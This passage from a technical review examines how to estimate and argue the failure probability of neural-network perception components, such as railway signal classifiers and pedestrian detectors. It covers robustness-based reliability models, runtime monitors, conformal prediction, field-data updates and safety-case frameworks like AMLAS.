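Instead of filling the whole input space with cells, they test a ball around each known image, meaning all images in which no pixel differs by more than a set amount. The second network rebuilds a clean image to serve as the centre, and the radius is smaller than r. Because errors inside a ball may be extremely rare, they estimate the misclassified share by multilevel splitting. They also test only a random selection of k balls and take a weighted average:

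estimated pmi = Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the estimated density at the ball's centre. These weights would be right if the balls were chosen evenly from the whole input space, but they come from a data set in which common kinds of image already appear more often. The published procedure therefore seems to count the profile twice. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 images, with 700 from cell A, 250 from cell B and 50 from cell C. The plain average of their misclassified shares is 0.0132, which is the correct pmi. Weighting the images again by 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 gives 0.0029, which is too low by a factor of about four and a half. Dong and colleagues acknowledge only in general terms that how the balls are selected can introduce bias.

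The published variance formula also understates the uncertainty when weights are unequal, because it divides by k − 1 as if every ball counted equally. If 100 of 10,000 balls have 1,000 times the weight of the rest, the average is about as precise as one from 120 equally weighted balls, and the formula gives a standard deviation about nine times too small. The formula also omits uncertainty about the profile and about the share in each ball, which the authors assume is negligible. They argue that this is reasonable when k is much smaller than the data set, but in their MNIST experiment k was 70,000, the size of the whole collection.

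The railway supplier's proof could in principle replace sampling within a ball. Dong and colleagues suggest using the share of a cell that a proof covers and counting the rest as misclassified. On the square, a proof that covers 99% of a cell's width in both directions leaves about 2% of its area uncovered. For an image with 196,608 numbers, a proof that covers 99% of the range of each number covers less than one part in 10⁸⁵⁸ of the cell, so the assessor would have to count almost the whole cell as misclassified.

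### Results for images and robots

The image experiments compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on images altered to cause mistakes. The radius is the largest change to any pixel, as a share of the brightness range.

| Images and training | Test error | Radius | Balls tested | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 30% | 70,000 | 0.047% |
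| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 30% | 70,000 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 10% | 25,000 | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 10% | 25,000 | 9.7% |

For the ordinary networks, the estimated pmi is about 50 times lower than the test error on MNIST and almost four times higher on CIFAR-10. Each test used 10,000 images, so chance would shift the measured test error by less than half a percentage point either way. Both estimates would badly mislead someone expecting images like those in the test set.

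The assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a ball probably explains much of the CIFAR-10 result. Under this assumption, every pixel changes randomly and independently by up to 10% of the brightness range, which looks like heavy static. Around one selected image, the ordinary network misclassified 42% of such copies, whereas the adversarially trained network's estimated share was about 2 in 10²². A camera that produces little static would hardly ever record such images. Dong's group justifies the assumption on the grounds that inputs in a small region probably differ only by noise. The group accepts that real changes, such as those in lighting, may follow other patterns and that a safety case would have to justify the choice of distribution.

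For MNIST, the low estimate comes from the weights. The unweighted average was higher than the test error, so it was at least 50 times the estimated pmi. The network's mistakes must be mostly on unusual digits with low weights, where counting the profile twice distorts the estimate most. The number of balls also suggests that the experiment included the 60,000 training images, on which the ordinary network's error was only 0.5%.

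These problems can change which network a developer chooses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi by more than two-thirds but nearly doubled the test error. The ordinary network is therefore the better choice if the developer expects clean images, and the adversarially trained network is better if they expect heavy static. The developer needs to find out what kind of noise the camera produces before using the estimate to choose between them.

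Dong and colleagues also applied the model to two robots, each using the object-detection network YOLOv3. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognize six objects. Its profile was fairly flat, so the estimated pmi was close to the unweighted average. Adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi.

The ground vehicle was a real robot that had to recognize five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its average precision on test images, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. The researchers warn that adversarial training can make a network less reliable if it lowers accuracy too much. Both robot studies compare the estimated pmi with the unweighted average, not with errors counted on later missions. They therefore show that the method can be carried out on a robot, but not that its predictions are accurate.

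A smaller study examined CORONET, a decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The model's estimate agreed with one from 100,000 random samples. This agreement is a useful check of the calculation for a simple classifier, but it doesn't test the method against errors made in hospitals.

Dong and colleagues describe their approach as enlarging the test set with extra cases around each original image. They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning is equally rigorous with weaker assumptions. This may be true among models that use robustness evidence, but ordinary operational testing needs only independent, representative inputs with correct labels. A thousand noisy copies of one photograph provide a lot of evidence about the effects of noise, but they are not a thousand independent tests and provide little evidence about how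 the network will handle a new photograph.

### Testing classes found inside the network

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), at the University of Bremen, divide up the input space differently in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. They consider a camera system that must report obstacles on the track for freight trains with no staff on board. They take the tolerable rate of reporting a clear track when there is an obstacle to be once in 10 million hours.

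Their method uses the network's calculations to define the regions. Two images belong to the same class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the network classifies every intermediate image as an obstacle. The tester then draws random images from a large database of real obstacles until every class has appeared at least once. If many of the images fit no class, the network is failing to detect obstacles, so the developers retrain it, work out the new classes and start again.

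The expected number of draws comes from a classic puzzle about collecting a full set of coupons. If class i has probability pᵢ, the number is:

E(draws) = ∫₀^∞ [ 1 − Πᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx)) ] dx

For three classes with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, it takes about 21 draws on average to see every class at least once, and 20 to see the rarest class alone.

This approach has two advantages over the cell model. It doesn't need an estimate of r, and the correct answer never depends on the network's output, because every image in the database shows an obstacle. But the tester needs a very large, representative database and independent draws from it.

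Gleirscher and colleagues want to avoid simply counting errors in a random sample, because the sample must be very large when errors are rare. Covering every class doesn't remove that difficulty by itself. Suppose the network fails to recognize some kind of obstacle that makes up a share p of all obstacles. The chance that n random images include none of that kind is (1 − p)ⁿ, regardless of how many known classes have appeared. After 21 images, the chance of having missed a kind that makes up 5% of obstacles is 34%, and for a kind that makes up one in 10,000 it is 99.8%. A stronger conclusion from the same number of images would need an extra assumption, such as that unknown kinds of obstacle are no rarer than known ones.

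Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the test further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer technical report for a research project led by Airbus, and add an upper confidence limit for the remaining error probability. They argue that showing the tests have covered the network thoroughly requires looking inside it. Such coverage helps find parts of the network that a test has missed. But it concerns what the network has learned to call an obstacle, and the dangerous cases are the obstacles it hasn't learned to recognize.

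The result is the probability of missing an obstacle that is present, so converting it to a rate per hour requires knowing how often trains encounter obstacles. A detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 would meet the target if a train encountered an obstacle no more than once in 1,000 hours. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published performance data that a single camera channel with a neural network can't meet the target. They propose three modules, each with two channels, and calculate that this design would meet the target at speeds up to 120 km/h, provided that the channels and modules fail independently. They would use a further statistical test to check whether the two channels are independent.

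## Keeping the claim valid in operation

A claimed failure probability can become wrong after approval even if nobody touches the network, because the weather, the route or the camera may change. Suppose a railway classifier misreads 0.005% of images in clear air and 0.5% in fog, and f is the share of images with fog. Then:

pmi = (1 − f) × 0.005% + f × 0.5%

| Share of images with fog | pmi | Errors |
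|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 0.00995% | 1 in 10,050 |
| 2% | 0.0149% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 5% | 0.0298% | 1 in 3,400 |
| 10% | 0.0545% | 1 in 1,800 |

A claim of fewer than one error in 10,000 images holds only while foggy images make up less than about 1% of the total. A supplier who knows the error rates for foggy and clear images can restate the claim for a foggier line by putting that line's share of foggy images into the formula.

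The supplier can also make a claim that holds for any mix of clear air and fog. If the network gets 30,000 independent images right in each condition, its pmi is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence for every mix, because a mixture can't have a higher error rate than its worst part. But collecting 30,000 independent images of fog could take years.

Both approaches assume that the error rate in fog stays the same. "Fog" can mean light mist or visibility of 20 metres, so the old rate may not apply to a line where the fog is denser.

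A new condition has no known error rate to put into the formula, so the only safe assumption is that the network gets every such image wrong. With a pmi of 0.005% in known conditions, the claim would then fail if more than one image in 20,000 showed snow. The supplier has to test the network in snow or make sure the train doesn't rely on it in those conditions. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) criticizes AMLAS, an established process for building safety arguments about machine learning, for not sufficiently covering changes in conditions such as frost or dimmer light. The paper proposes an extension in which developers argue before deployment that performance will hold up.

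### What runtime monitors observe

A runtime monitor can detect some of these changes while the system is running. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) classifies monitors by what they check. Its example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

One kind checks the operating conditions. Dario's group compares the aircraft's position and angle, which other sensors supply, with a permitted approach path. For instance, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and roll no more than 10 degrees. Engineers can verify such simple rules by conventional methods. Only about 64% of the group's 12,212 training images met these limits, so it removed the rest before training.

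Out-of-distribution detection checks for inputs that differ from the training data. The runway monitor measures each image's brightness, colour saturation, irregularity and number of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is outside the usual range. If each range leaves out 1% of normal images, the four checks together reject up to 4% of them. However, how unusual an image is doesn't reliably predict whether the network will misread it. The network may get strange images right, and it may misread low-sun images even though the training data contained many of them.

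Other monitors check the network's internal values. For the runway network, Dario and colleagues record, for every correct detection in training, the values in the last layer before the output. They sort these values into groups and draw a box around each group. A box is a lowest and highest value for each unit. In operation, the monitor rejects any detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

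A monitor can also use the network's uncertainty, such as a low score for the winning answer. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, explain that these scores tend to be overconfident because training rewards the network for giving the labelled class a score of 100%. A monitor can instead run the network several times with some connections randomly switched off and measure how much the answers vary. Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that, for safety, it's enough to set an uncertainty threshold and measure how many faults it catches, separately for each kind of fault, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car. This doesn't require working out what the uncertainty number means.

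Finally, a monitor can compare the network with another source, such as radar or a map of signal positions. If the map shows a signal ahead and the network detects none, the monitor can reject the output even when the network's score is high. This check works only where the other source measures the same thing as the network.

### Setting the threshold and reacting

Most monitors produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which the monitor rejects an image. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, run their monitor on clean images and choose the threshold that rejects a target share of them, say 1%. They then keep it fixed, although a new camera may require a new threshold. This procedure controls how many clean images the monitor rejects, but the developer can only measure how many errors it catches by testing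 it on images that the network gets wrong.

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three ways a system can react to a rejection. It can go into a safe state, for example by stopping the vehicle. It can switch to a backup, preferably a simple controller without a neural network. Or it can continue more cautiously, for example by slowing down and asking the driver to take over. Which reactions are suitable depends on the application, since a train can treat an unread signal as red, but an aircraft about to land can't just stop.

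### How many errors a monitor has to catch

Suppose a network has a pmi of 1%, and its monitor catches 90% of the errors while rejecting 5% of all inputs. Out of a million inputs, the network gets 10,000 wrong. The monitor rejects 50,000 inputs, of which 9,000 are errors and 41,000 are correct answers. That leaves 1,000 errors among 950,000 accepted inputs, or about 0.1%. In general, if the monitor catches a share c of the errors and rejects a share r of all inputs:

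pmi among accepted inputs = pmi × (1 − c) / (1 − r)

| Errors caught | Errors left per million inputs | Error rate among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1 in 95,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 1 in 950,000 |

To get the error rate down to one in a million, the monitor has to catch about 99.99% of errors. The rejection rate in the table stays at 5%, but a stricter threshold usually rejects more correct answers. Bensalem and colleagues observed in 2023 that a monitor that rejects everything makes the network perfectly safe but useless. Dario's group therefore measures the errors a monitor removes, the errors it lets through and the correct outputs it rejects.

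The monitor also doesn't reduce the amount of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it catches 99.99% of errors, the developer needs to test it on about 30,000 representative errors, and it must catch all of them. A network with a pmi of 1% makes that many errors in about 3 million images. To test the network and monitor together for an error rate of one in a million, the developer would need about the same number of accepted images, all classified correctly.

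A change in the weather also changes how often the monitor rejects images. If it rejects 1% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, it rejects 1.6% of all images when 1% are foggy and 6.9% when 10% are. The extra rejections may keep the train safe, but they also make it stop or slow down more often.

### Measurements in bad weather

Becker and colleagues tested how well their monitor distinguishes normal images from degraded ones. They report AUROC, the chance that a random degraded image gets a higher score than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. On images with severe artificial damage, such as blur or noise, the monitor reached 97%. The best method based on the detectors' own uncertainty reached 78%.

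Real weather was harder. The table gives the results for one collection of road images, with and without artificial weather in the monitor's training.

| Real condition | AUROC without artificial weather in training | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | 68.9% | 71.9% |
| Dense fog | 77.4% | 81.5% |
| Heavy rain | 78.8% | 86.7% |

The AUROC for dense fog in another collection was much higher, at 97.3%. But a monitor with a seemingly high AUROC can still miss many images. If the scores for normal and foggy images follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold rejects 5% of normal images, a monitor with an AUROC of 81.5% would catch only about 35% of the foggy images, while one with an AUROC of 97.3% would catch about 86%.

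These figures also count foggy images rather than errors. Becker's group says its score isn't meant to predict whether the detector will fail, since the detector may cope with some degraded images and fail on some clear ones. The results can't be used directly in the formula above, but they give little reason to expect a monitor of this kind to catch 99.99% of errors.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) measures something closer to safety, using models that produce both a driving path and an explanation in words. Its alarm compares a model's output for a clear image with its output for the same image with artificial fog added. The alarm caught 76.5% of unsafe events in light fog and 60% in heavy fog, while false alarms rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. A car driving in fog has no clear image of the same scene to compare, and the paper doesn't claim that the alarm could be used on the road.

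Yang and Wang report a better result from a driving simulator. Their monitor checks a written rule that the network must detect a pedestrian within 30 metres with a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 runs with rain, glare, fog or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so the false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run with 95% confidence. By the same type of calculation, the true detection rate could be as low as 79%.

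The test also favoured the monitor, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the network's output broke the rule the monitor was checking. In both failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue, but a car can only apply that rule if something other than the network detects the pedestrian.

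### Guarantees from boxes of past cases

Boxes around a network's internal values can also support proofs. The proof by Cheng's group for an Audi network applied only if those values stayed within the range seen in training. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) explains how a box monitor can check this condition for every image. It also notes that boxes are imprecise. A box around 100 values contains combinations that never occurred in training. If the recorded combinations filled a ball, the ball would take up less than one part in 10⁶⁹ of the box.

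Bensalem and colleagues propose using boxes for a statistical guarantee. They group past cases with similar internal values and record whether the network was right. The monitor accepts a new input that falls in a box of correct cases and rejects one that falls in a box of errors. The guarantee has two levels:

P(error rate in box b ≤ εb) > 1 − δb

P(share of new inputs outside the confirmed boxes ≤ εM) > 1 − δM

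The bound for each box limits the error rate among inputs that resemble its past cases. The bound on the boxes together limits how often an input resembles no box's past cases. For each bound, δ is the accepted chance that it is wrong.

Bensalem's group left combining these bounds into one failure probability for future work, and nobody appears to have published it since. A crude version is easy to derive. An error requires either an input outside the boxes or a wrong answer inside one, so the pmi is at most εM plus the largest εb. For a pmi below 1 in 10,000, each could be 1 in 20,000. At 95% confidence, the developer would need about 60,000 new inputs that all fall inside the boxes, and about 60,000 correct answers in every box. With 1,000 boxes, that is 60 million labelled images, compared with 30,000 for an ordinary test. The developer must also count cases that were not used to draw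 the boxes, because a box drawn around correct answers will contain few errors among the cases used to draw it.

In return, the claim would hold for any mix of the boxes, like the claim that covers both fog and clear air. It would still require the error rate inside each box to stay the same. If fog produces internal values similar to those of easy clear images, foggy images will fall in the same boxes and may have a much higher error rate there.

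A guarantee like this also allows some failures even when it holds. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes this point about the scenario approach, which designs systems from random samples and gives a limit on their failure rate with a stated confidence. The guarantee covers most cases, so it can't rule out rare but critical failures.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each image a set of possible labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. It takes a few steps:

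1. The developer runs the network on n labelled images that it didn't see in training.
2. For each image, the developer computes how badly the correct label scored, for example as 1 minus the network's score for it.
3. The developer sorts these n numbers and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. Here α is the accepted share of misses.
4. For a new image, the set contains every label for which 1 minus the score is at most q.

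With 999 images and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest number. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The chance that it is among the lowest 950 is 95%, so:

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α

A train could treat any prediction set that contains "red" as a red signal. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) covers another use of conformal prediction, which is to provide a statistical guarantee for a monitor that predicts whether a system will reach a certain state.

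The guarantee is an average over all images. If 90% of images are clear and 10% are foggy, and the sets contain the correct label for 99% of the clear images but only 59% of the foggy ones, the average is still 95%. If the share of foggy images then rises to 30%, the average falls to 87%. The developer can choose a separate limit for fog, but needs labelled images of fog to do so. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 of these images, because with fewer the set has to include every label. Without further assumptions, no method can promise useful coverage for every single image, since nearly every new photograph is unlike any the developer has labelled.

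The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the images on which the network gives a single answer. Suppose 20% of a two-class network's sets contain both labels. Those sets always include the correct label, so all the misses fall among the other 80%, and a 5% miss rate overall means 6.25% among them.

### Updating the claim from field data

A railway can measure changes in the weather without labelling the signals. If it expected fog in 1% of images and finds it in 150 of 10,000 independent ones, it can restate the pmi in the example as about 1 in 8,000. But images from one foggy week aren't independent, and they provide little evidence about the rest of the year.

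A change in the error rate itself is harder to notice. Suppose the pmi doubles from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, and the railway labels a random sample of 30,000 images each year. The expected number of errors rises from three to six. An alarm triggered by seven or more errors would go off in about 3% of normal years, but it would miss the doubling about 60% of the time.

The sample has to include images that the monitor accepted, because labelling only rejected images would never reveal the errors the monitor missed. Rejected images are still useful for retraining, as Yang and Wang propose.

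Field data can also strengthen a claim. If the network classifies 30,000 test images without error and then another 30,000 in operation, the 95% upper bound on its error rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. With one error in the second set, the bound would be about 1 in 12,600. These figures assume that the railway fixed both sample sizes in advance and that conditions stayed the same. An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference can count the new images in a similar way. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) recommends that developers continue this process by proving that the remaining risk is below a threshold and then repeatedly lowering the threshold.

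Peper and colleagues propose a check that uses new labelled data to test whether an older model of a network's errors still applies. In their simulated route-following task, each data set contained 1,000 runs. The check gave 65–78% confidence that the model still applied to four data sets from the original environment, and 0% for ten altered environments.

The separation is clear, but the changes were large. Even the mildest of the ten cut the success rate from 100% to about 50%. Peper's group left out smaller changes because it couldn't be certain they were outside the model's range. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the check would detect a drop from 99.99% to 99.9%, which would matter a great deal to a railway.

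When the operating conditions have changed, updating the number in the safety claim isn't enough. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that developers must also update the description of the intended operating conditions and the safety documents that depend on it.

### What a software update changes

An update raises the opposite problem, because the network changes while the conditions may stay the same. The old test results don't count directly for the new version, but a comparison can save some of their value. The developer runs both versions on the same recorded images, which takes no labelling, and then labels only the images on which they disagree. Wherever the versions agree, the new one is wrong only if the old one was. Therefore:

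new pmi ≤ old pmi + share of images that only the new version gets wrong

Suppose two versions of a red-or-green classifier disagree on 50 of a million independent images, and the labels show that the new version is right on 40 and wrong on 10. With 95% confidence, the update adds fewer than 17 errors per million images. An old bound of 1 error in 10,000 images then becomes about 1.17 in 10,000, without counting the 40 corrections. Because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the combined confidence is 90%. The developer needs to label only the 50 images, but the full million must represent future operation and stay out of the retraining.

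This works best for small updates. If the versions disagree on 1% of images, the developer has to label 10,000 of the million, and the new version may have introduced many more errors.

The comparison also covers only the network's answers. Retraining changes the internal values, so the developer has to redraw any boxes around them and recalibrate the threshold and the conformal limit q. Becker and colleagues note that a change to the detector's design may require retraining their monitor. Proofs of local robustness, like the railway supplier's, apply only to the exact network the verifier checked, so the supplier has to rerun the verifier after every update.

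## The safety case, and whether numbers should be demanded

Suppose the railway supplier now has a limit for the pmi, 30,000 test images without an error, some robustness proofs and a runtime monitor. An assessor still has to decide whether all this shows that the train is safe. The safety case has to connect the evidence to that conclusion, partly by calculation and partly by judgement.

### From "acceptably safe" to a bound on the pmi

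Dong and colleagues use a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). Each claim rests on narrower claims, which eventually rest on evidence. Any assumption in an argument becomes a side-claim that needs its own support. An argument can split a claim into parts, replace it with an equivalent one, make a vague term precise, calculate a value or cite evidence directly.

For the supplier's train, their template starts with the claim that the signal-reading system is acceptably safe on a stated line. Nobody can test "acceptably safe", so the supplier replaces it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. This step is a judgement that depends on a side-claim that the requirements are clear, cover every hazard and set the tolerable risk at the right level.

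The supplier then separates the numerical requirements from the rest and uses a fault tree to calculate how to divide them among the train's parts. This calculation relies on the judgement that the tree includes every important cause and that the events it treats as independent really are.

For the camera, this leads to the claim that object detection is safe enough. Dong and colleagues split it into four claims: the network classifies each object correctly, locates it correctly, detects it in time and keeps track of it. They develop only the claim about classification. A network that reads a red signal correctly but assigns it to the neighbouring track would satisfy that claim and could still cause an accident.

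The precise form of the classification claim is that the pmi is below the required limit, with a stated confidence. Only dangerous misclassifications count. Each object contributes one input, the first image in which it appears, which makes it more reasonable to treat the inputs as independent. It is a matter of judgement whether this measure captures what matters for safety.

The last step is to support the bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, which follows by calculation from 30,000 correct answers. The calculation relies on judgements that the images represent the line, that the labels are right and that the images are independent. At this step, Dong's group uses the cell-based model instead of plain testing and lists the model's assumptions as side-claims.

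A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, could check the calculations but not the truth of the judgements, which it would take as premises. Writing out the premises can still expose gaps. For example, the supplier may have tested randomly chosen frames, while the claim concerns first frames. A written safety case might call both error rates "the pmi", and a reader could miss the switch. A prover would not derive a bound for first frames from the bound for random frames without an added premise, such as that the network does at least as well on first frames. That premise is doubtful, because a signal is usually smallest and hardest to read when it first comes into view.

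### AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a process for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The process has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a standard argument pattern with their own evidence.

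AMLAS starts further down the claim tree than the template by Dong's group. It takes the tolerable risk and the requirements for the whole system as inputs and assumes that engineers have allocated them correctly, an assumption the system's own safety case has to support. Developers then translate the requirements into measurable properties because, as Hawkins and colleagues note, risk generally can't be measured directly from a model. One of their examples requires the component to detect any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 93%.

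AMLAS always calls for requirements on both performance and robustness, but it prescribes no formula for combining the results into a failure probability. Dong's template provides one but gives much less guidance on collecting data and training the network, so a supplier could use both.

They do have conflicting data requirements. AMLAS requires developers to consider balance, for instance between men and women in medical data, so that no group is neglected. A supplier who also uses the balanced images to estimate the pmi has to reweight the results first.

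### A published case for pedestrian detection

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for a perception component. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. A second network, which the project calls a safety cage, rejects detections that don't resemble the training data. The car brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the safety cage accepts the detection.

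The operating conditions are deliberately easy: a single-lane country road on a clear day, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian and a top speed of 70 km/h. Even so, the case needed 34 items of evidence and documentation. The table shows the results on 208,884 images not used in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
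| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of images | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produces too many false detections. The safety cage fixes this but makes the system miss far more pedestrians. Borg and colleagues worried about false braking because they considered it potentially fatal and almost impossible for the driver to counteract, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

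They conclude that the system meets all its requirements. Whether it meets the last one depends on which limit applies. The requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of runs, but the results table gives the limit as 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets only the limit in the table.

The misses are also very unevenly spread. With the safety cage, the network missed pedestrians in about 2% of cases within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image runs would contain two or more, but the measured share is about six times higher. In the published breakdown, the cage added 2,762 misses over all distances, 2,546 of them of adult men. The miss rate for men rose from 0.08% to 3.8%, while for women it stayed at about 0.1%. The system missed 0.6% of children within 80 metres and 24% of those further away, which supports the concern about first frames.

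In the simulator, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and in 25 randomly varied versions of them. It still hit the pedestrian in two of the original 25, which began with the car and pedestrian only 15 or 20 metres apart. It never braked for the cones and other simple shapes in the remaining tests. The 50 pedestrian runs were not a random sample of real driving. If they had been, they would show with 95% confidence that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than 6% of cases. Borg's group warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The false-detection rate is especially hard to transfer to real driving, because the simulated world contains only what the developers put there.

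The case is unusually open, and an outsider can check its figures. But Borg and colleagues took the 93% target from the example in AMLAS and checked it in their own tests. They did not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents, and they report no confidence levels for the results. The case therefore shows how to document a perception component thoroughly, but it does not estimate how often a car with SMIRK would hit someone.

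### How doubt limits the number

Any of the judgements in a claim tree might be wrong. Bishop and colleagues showed how much this matters when an assessor has confidence 1 − x that a system's pfd is at most y and can say nothing more. The chance that a random demand fails is then at most the worst-case expected pfd, with the 1 − x at y itself and the remaining x on a system that always fails:

P(a random demand fails) ≤ (1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

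An assessor who is 99% confident in a pfd of 1 in 100,000 can therefore claim only 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about 1 in 100. Lowering y would hardly help, because the claimed pfd can never be smaller than the doubt.

Bishop and colleagues had seen experts argue more loosely, building a strong case for 1 in 100,000, claiming only 1 in 1,000 as a precaution, and then treating the weaker figure as certain. The formula allows this only if the expert is just over 99.9% confident in the stronger claim.

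A few failure-free demands improve the bound a great deal, because a system that always fails would not survive the first one. After n successes, the worst place for the doubt is some lower value z, which gives:

P(a random demand fails) ≤ [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ · y + x(1 − z)ⁿ · z] / [(1 − x)(1 − y)ⁿ + x(1 − z)ⁿ]

Here z is whatever value makes the right-hand side largest. For 99% prior confidence in 1 in 100,000, the bound falls quickly:

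| Failure-free demands | Bound on the chance that a random demand fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 | 1 in 400 |
| 10 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 100 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 73,000 |

With more tests the bound approaches 1 in 100,000 but never falls below it. This limit disappears if the assessor gives some prior probability to the system having no faults. In one of Bishop's examples, an assessor is 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand is no worse than 1 in 2,000, and the system then handles 1,000 demands without failure. The bound is still about 1 in 2,000, but it becomes 1 in 5,300 if the assessor also began with a 50% belief that the system had no faults. Assessors could justify such a belief for few perception networks.

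An assessor could also set a limit on how bad the system might be. If the supplier can show beyond doubt that the pmi is at most 1 in 100, the 1% doubt adds only 0.01 × 0.01 to the bound, which is then about 1 in 9,100 before further testing.

All these improvements depend on sound tests, and for a perception network much of the doubt is about the tests themselves. If there is a 1% chance that the test images are nothing like the images in service, a perfect test score barely reduces that chance, and the bound stays near 1 in 100. The supplier would do better to spend money on checking the sample, or on trial runs along the real line, than on a longer test of the same kind.

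### Whether assessors should demand a number

Dong and colleagues hold that safety claims about learned components have to be probabilistic, because the components' behaviour is uncertain and a safety argument has to capture that uncertainty. Bishop and colleagues made a similar case for all software, and also asked for the assessor's confidence to be expressed as a number. They observe that experts often underestimate how uncertain the link is between a good development process and a dependable product. Without a failure probability, an assessor can't compare the risk with a tolerable level, or tell whether a backup needs to catch nine errors in ten or 999 in 1,000.

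Khlaaf disagrees. She extends her objection to random-failure measures to fault trees and other hardware techniques, which she considers unsuitable for AI-based systems. She also notes that the connection between individual failures and accidents is often unclear, and that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. For example, SMIRK could recognise a pedestrian perfectly, brake at full power as designed and cause a crash with a lorry behind. The pmi would not include this accident. She recommends assessing hazards for the whole system within precisely defined operating conditions.

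Her objection is strongest against a pmi whose assumptions nobody has checked. For example, the cell-based model's estimate for the digit classifier implied about a fiftieth as many errors as the classifier made on the test set. Giving a numerical confidence doesn't fix this problem, because that number may itself be a guess.

But Khlaaf's own framework uses probability, since it rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. In her example of a language model that produces biased text, the likelihood is "occasional", a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. An assessor needs some evidence to choose a band, and for a camera that reads signals, the most direct evidence available comes from counting errors on representative images. Khlaaf's argument is a good reason to begin with hazards and to distrust precise figures from elaborate models, but a weaker reason to accept a safety case that contains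 no measured error rate.

The supporters of numbers also concede part of her point. The template by Dong's group begins with a hazard study and keeps a separate branch for requirements that have no number. They still disagree with her about whether a learned component's error rate belongs in a fault tree. Her criticism is fair when the tree treats each wrong frame as an independent random fault, but it mostly doesn't apply when the basic event is missing a signal entirely, with a rate measured over complete approaches.

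### Keeping the network out of the safety function

Engineers can avoid much of the dispute by basing the safety claim on a conventional component. AMLAS allows this, since redundancy from components that are not learned may reduce the demands on the network. Christensen and colleagues went furthest, with correction tables that make the combined output correct at every grid point, however often the network errs.

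A backup also reduces the effect of doubt about the network. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a network's pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. In the worst case, the network always fails if the assessor is wrong, so the bound on its chance of failure is about 1 in 100, which is nearly useless. If a conventional channel independently catches 999 of every 1,000 failures, the worst-case chance that both fail is about 0.01 × 0.001, or a respectable 1 in 100,000, without any further evidence about the network.

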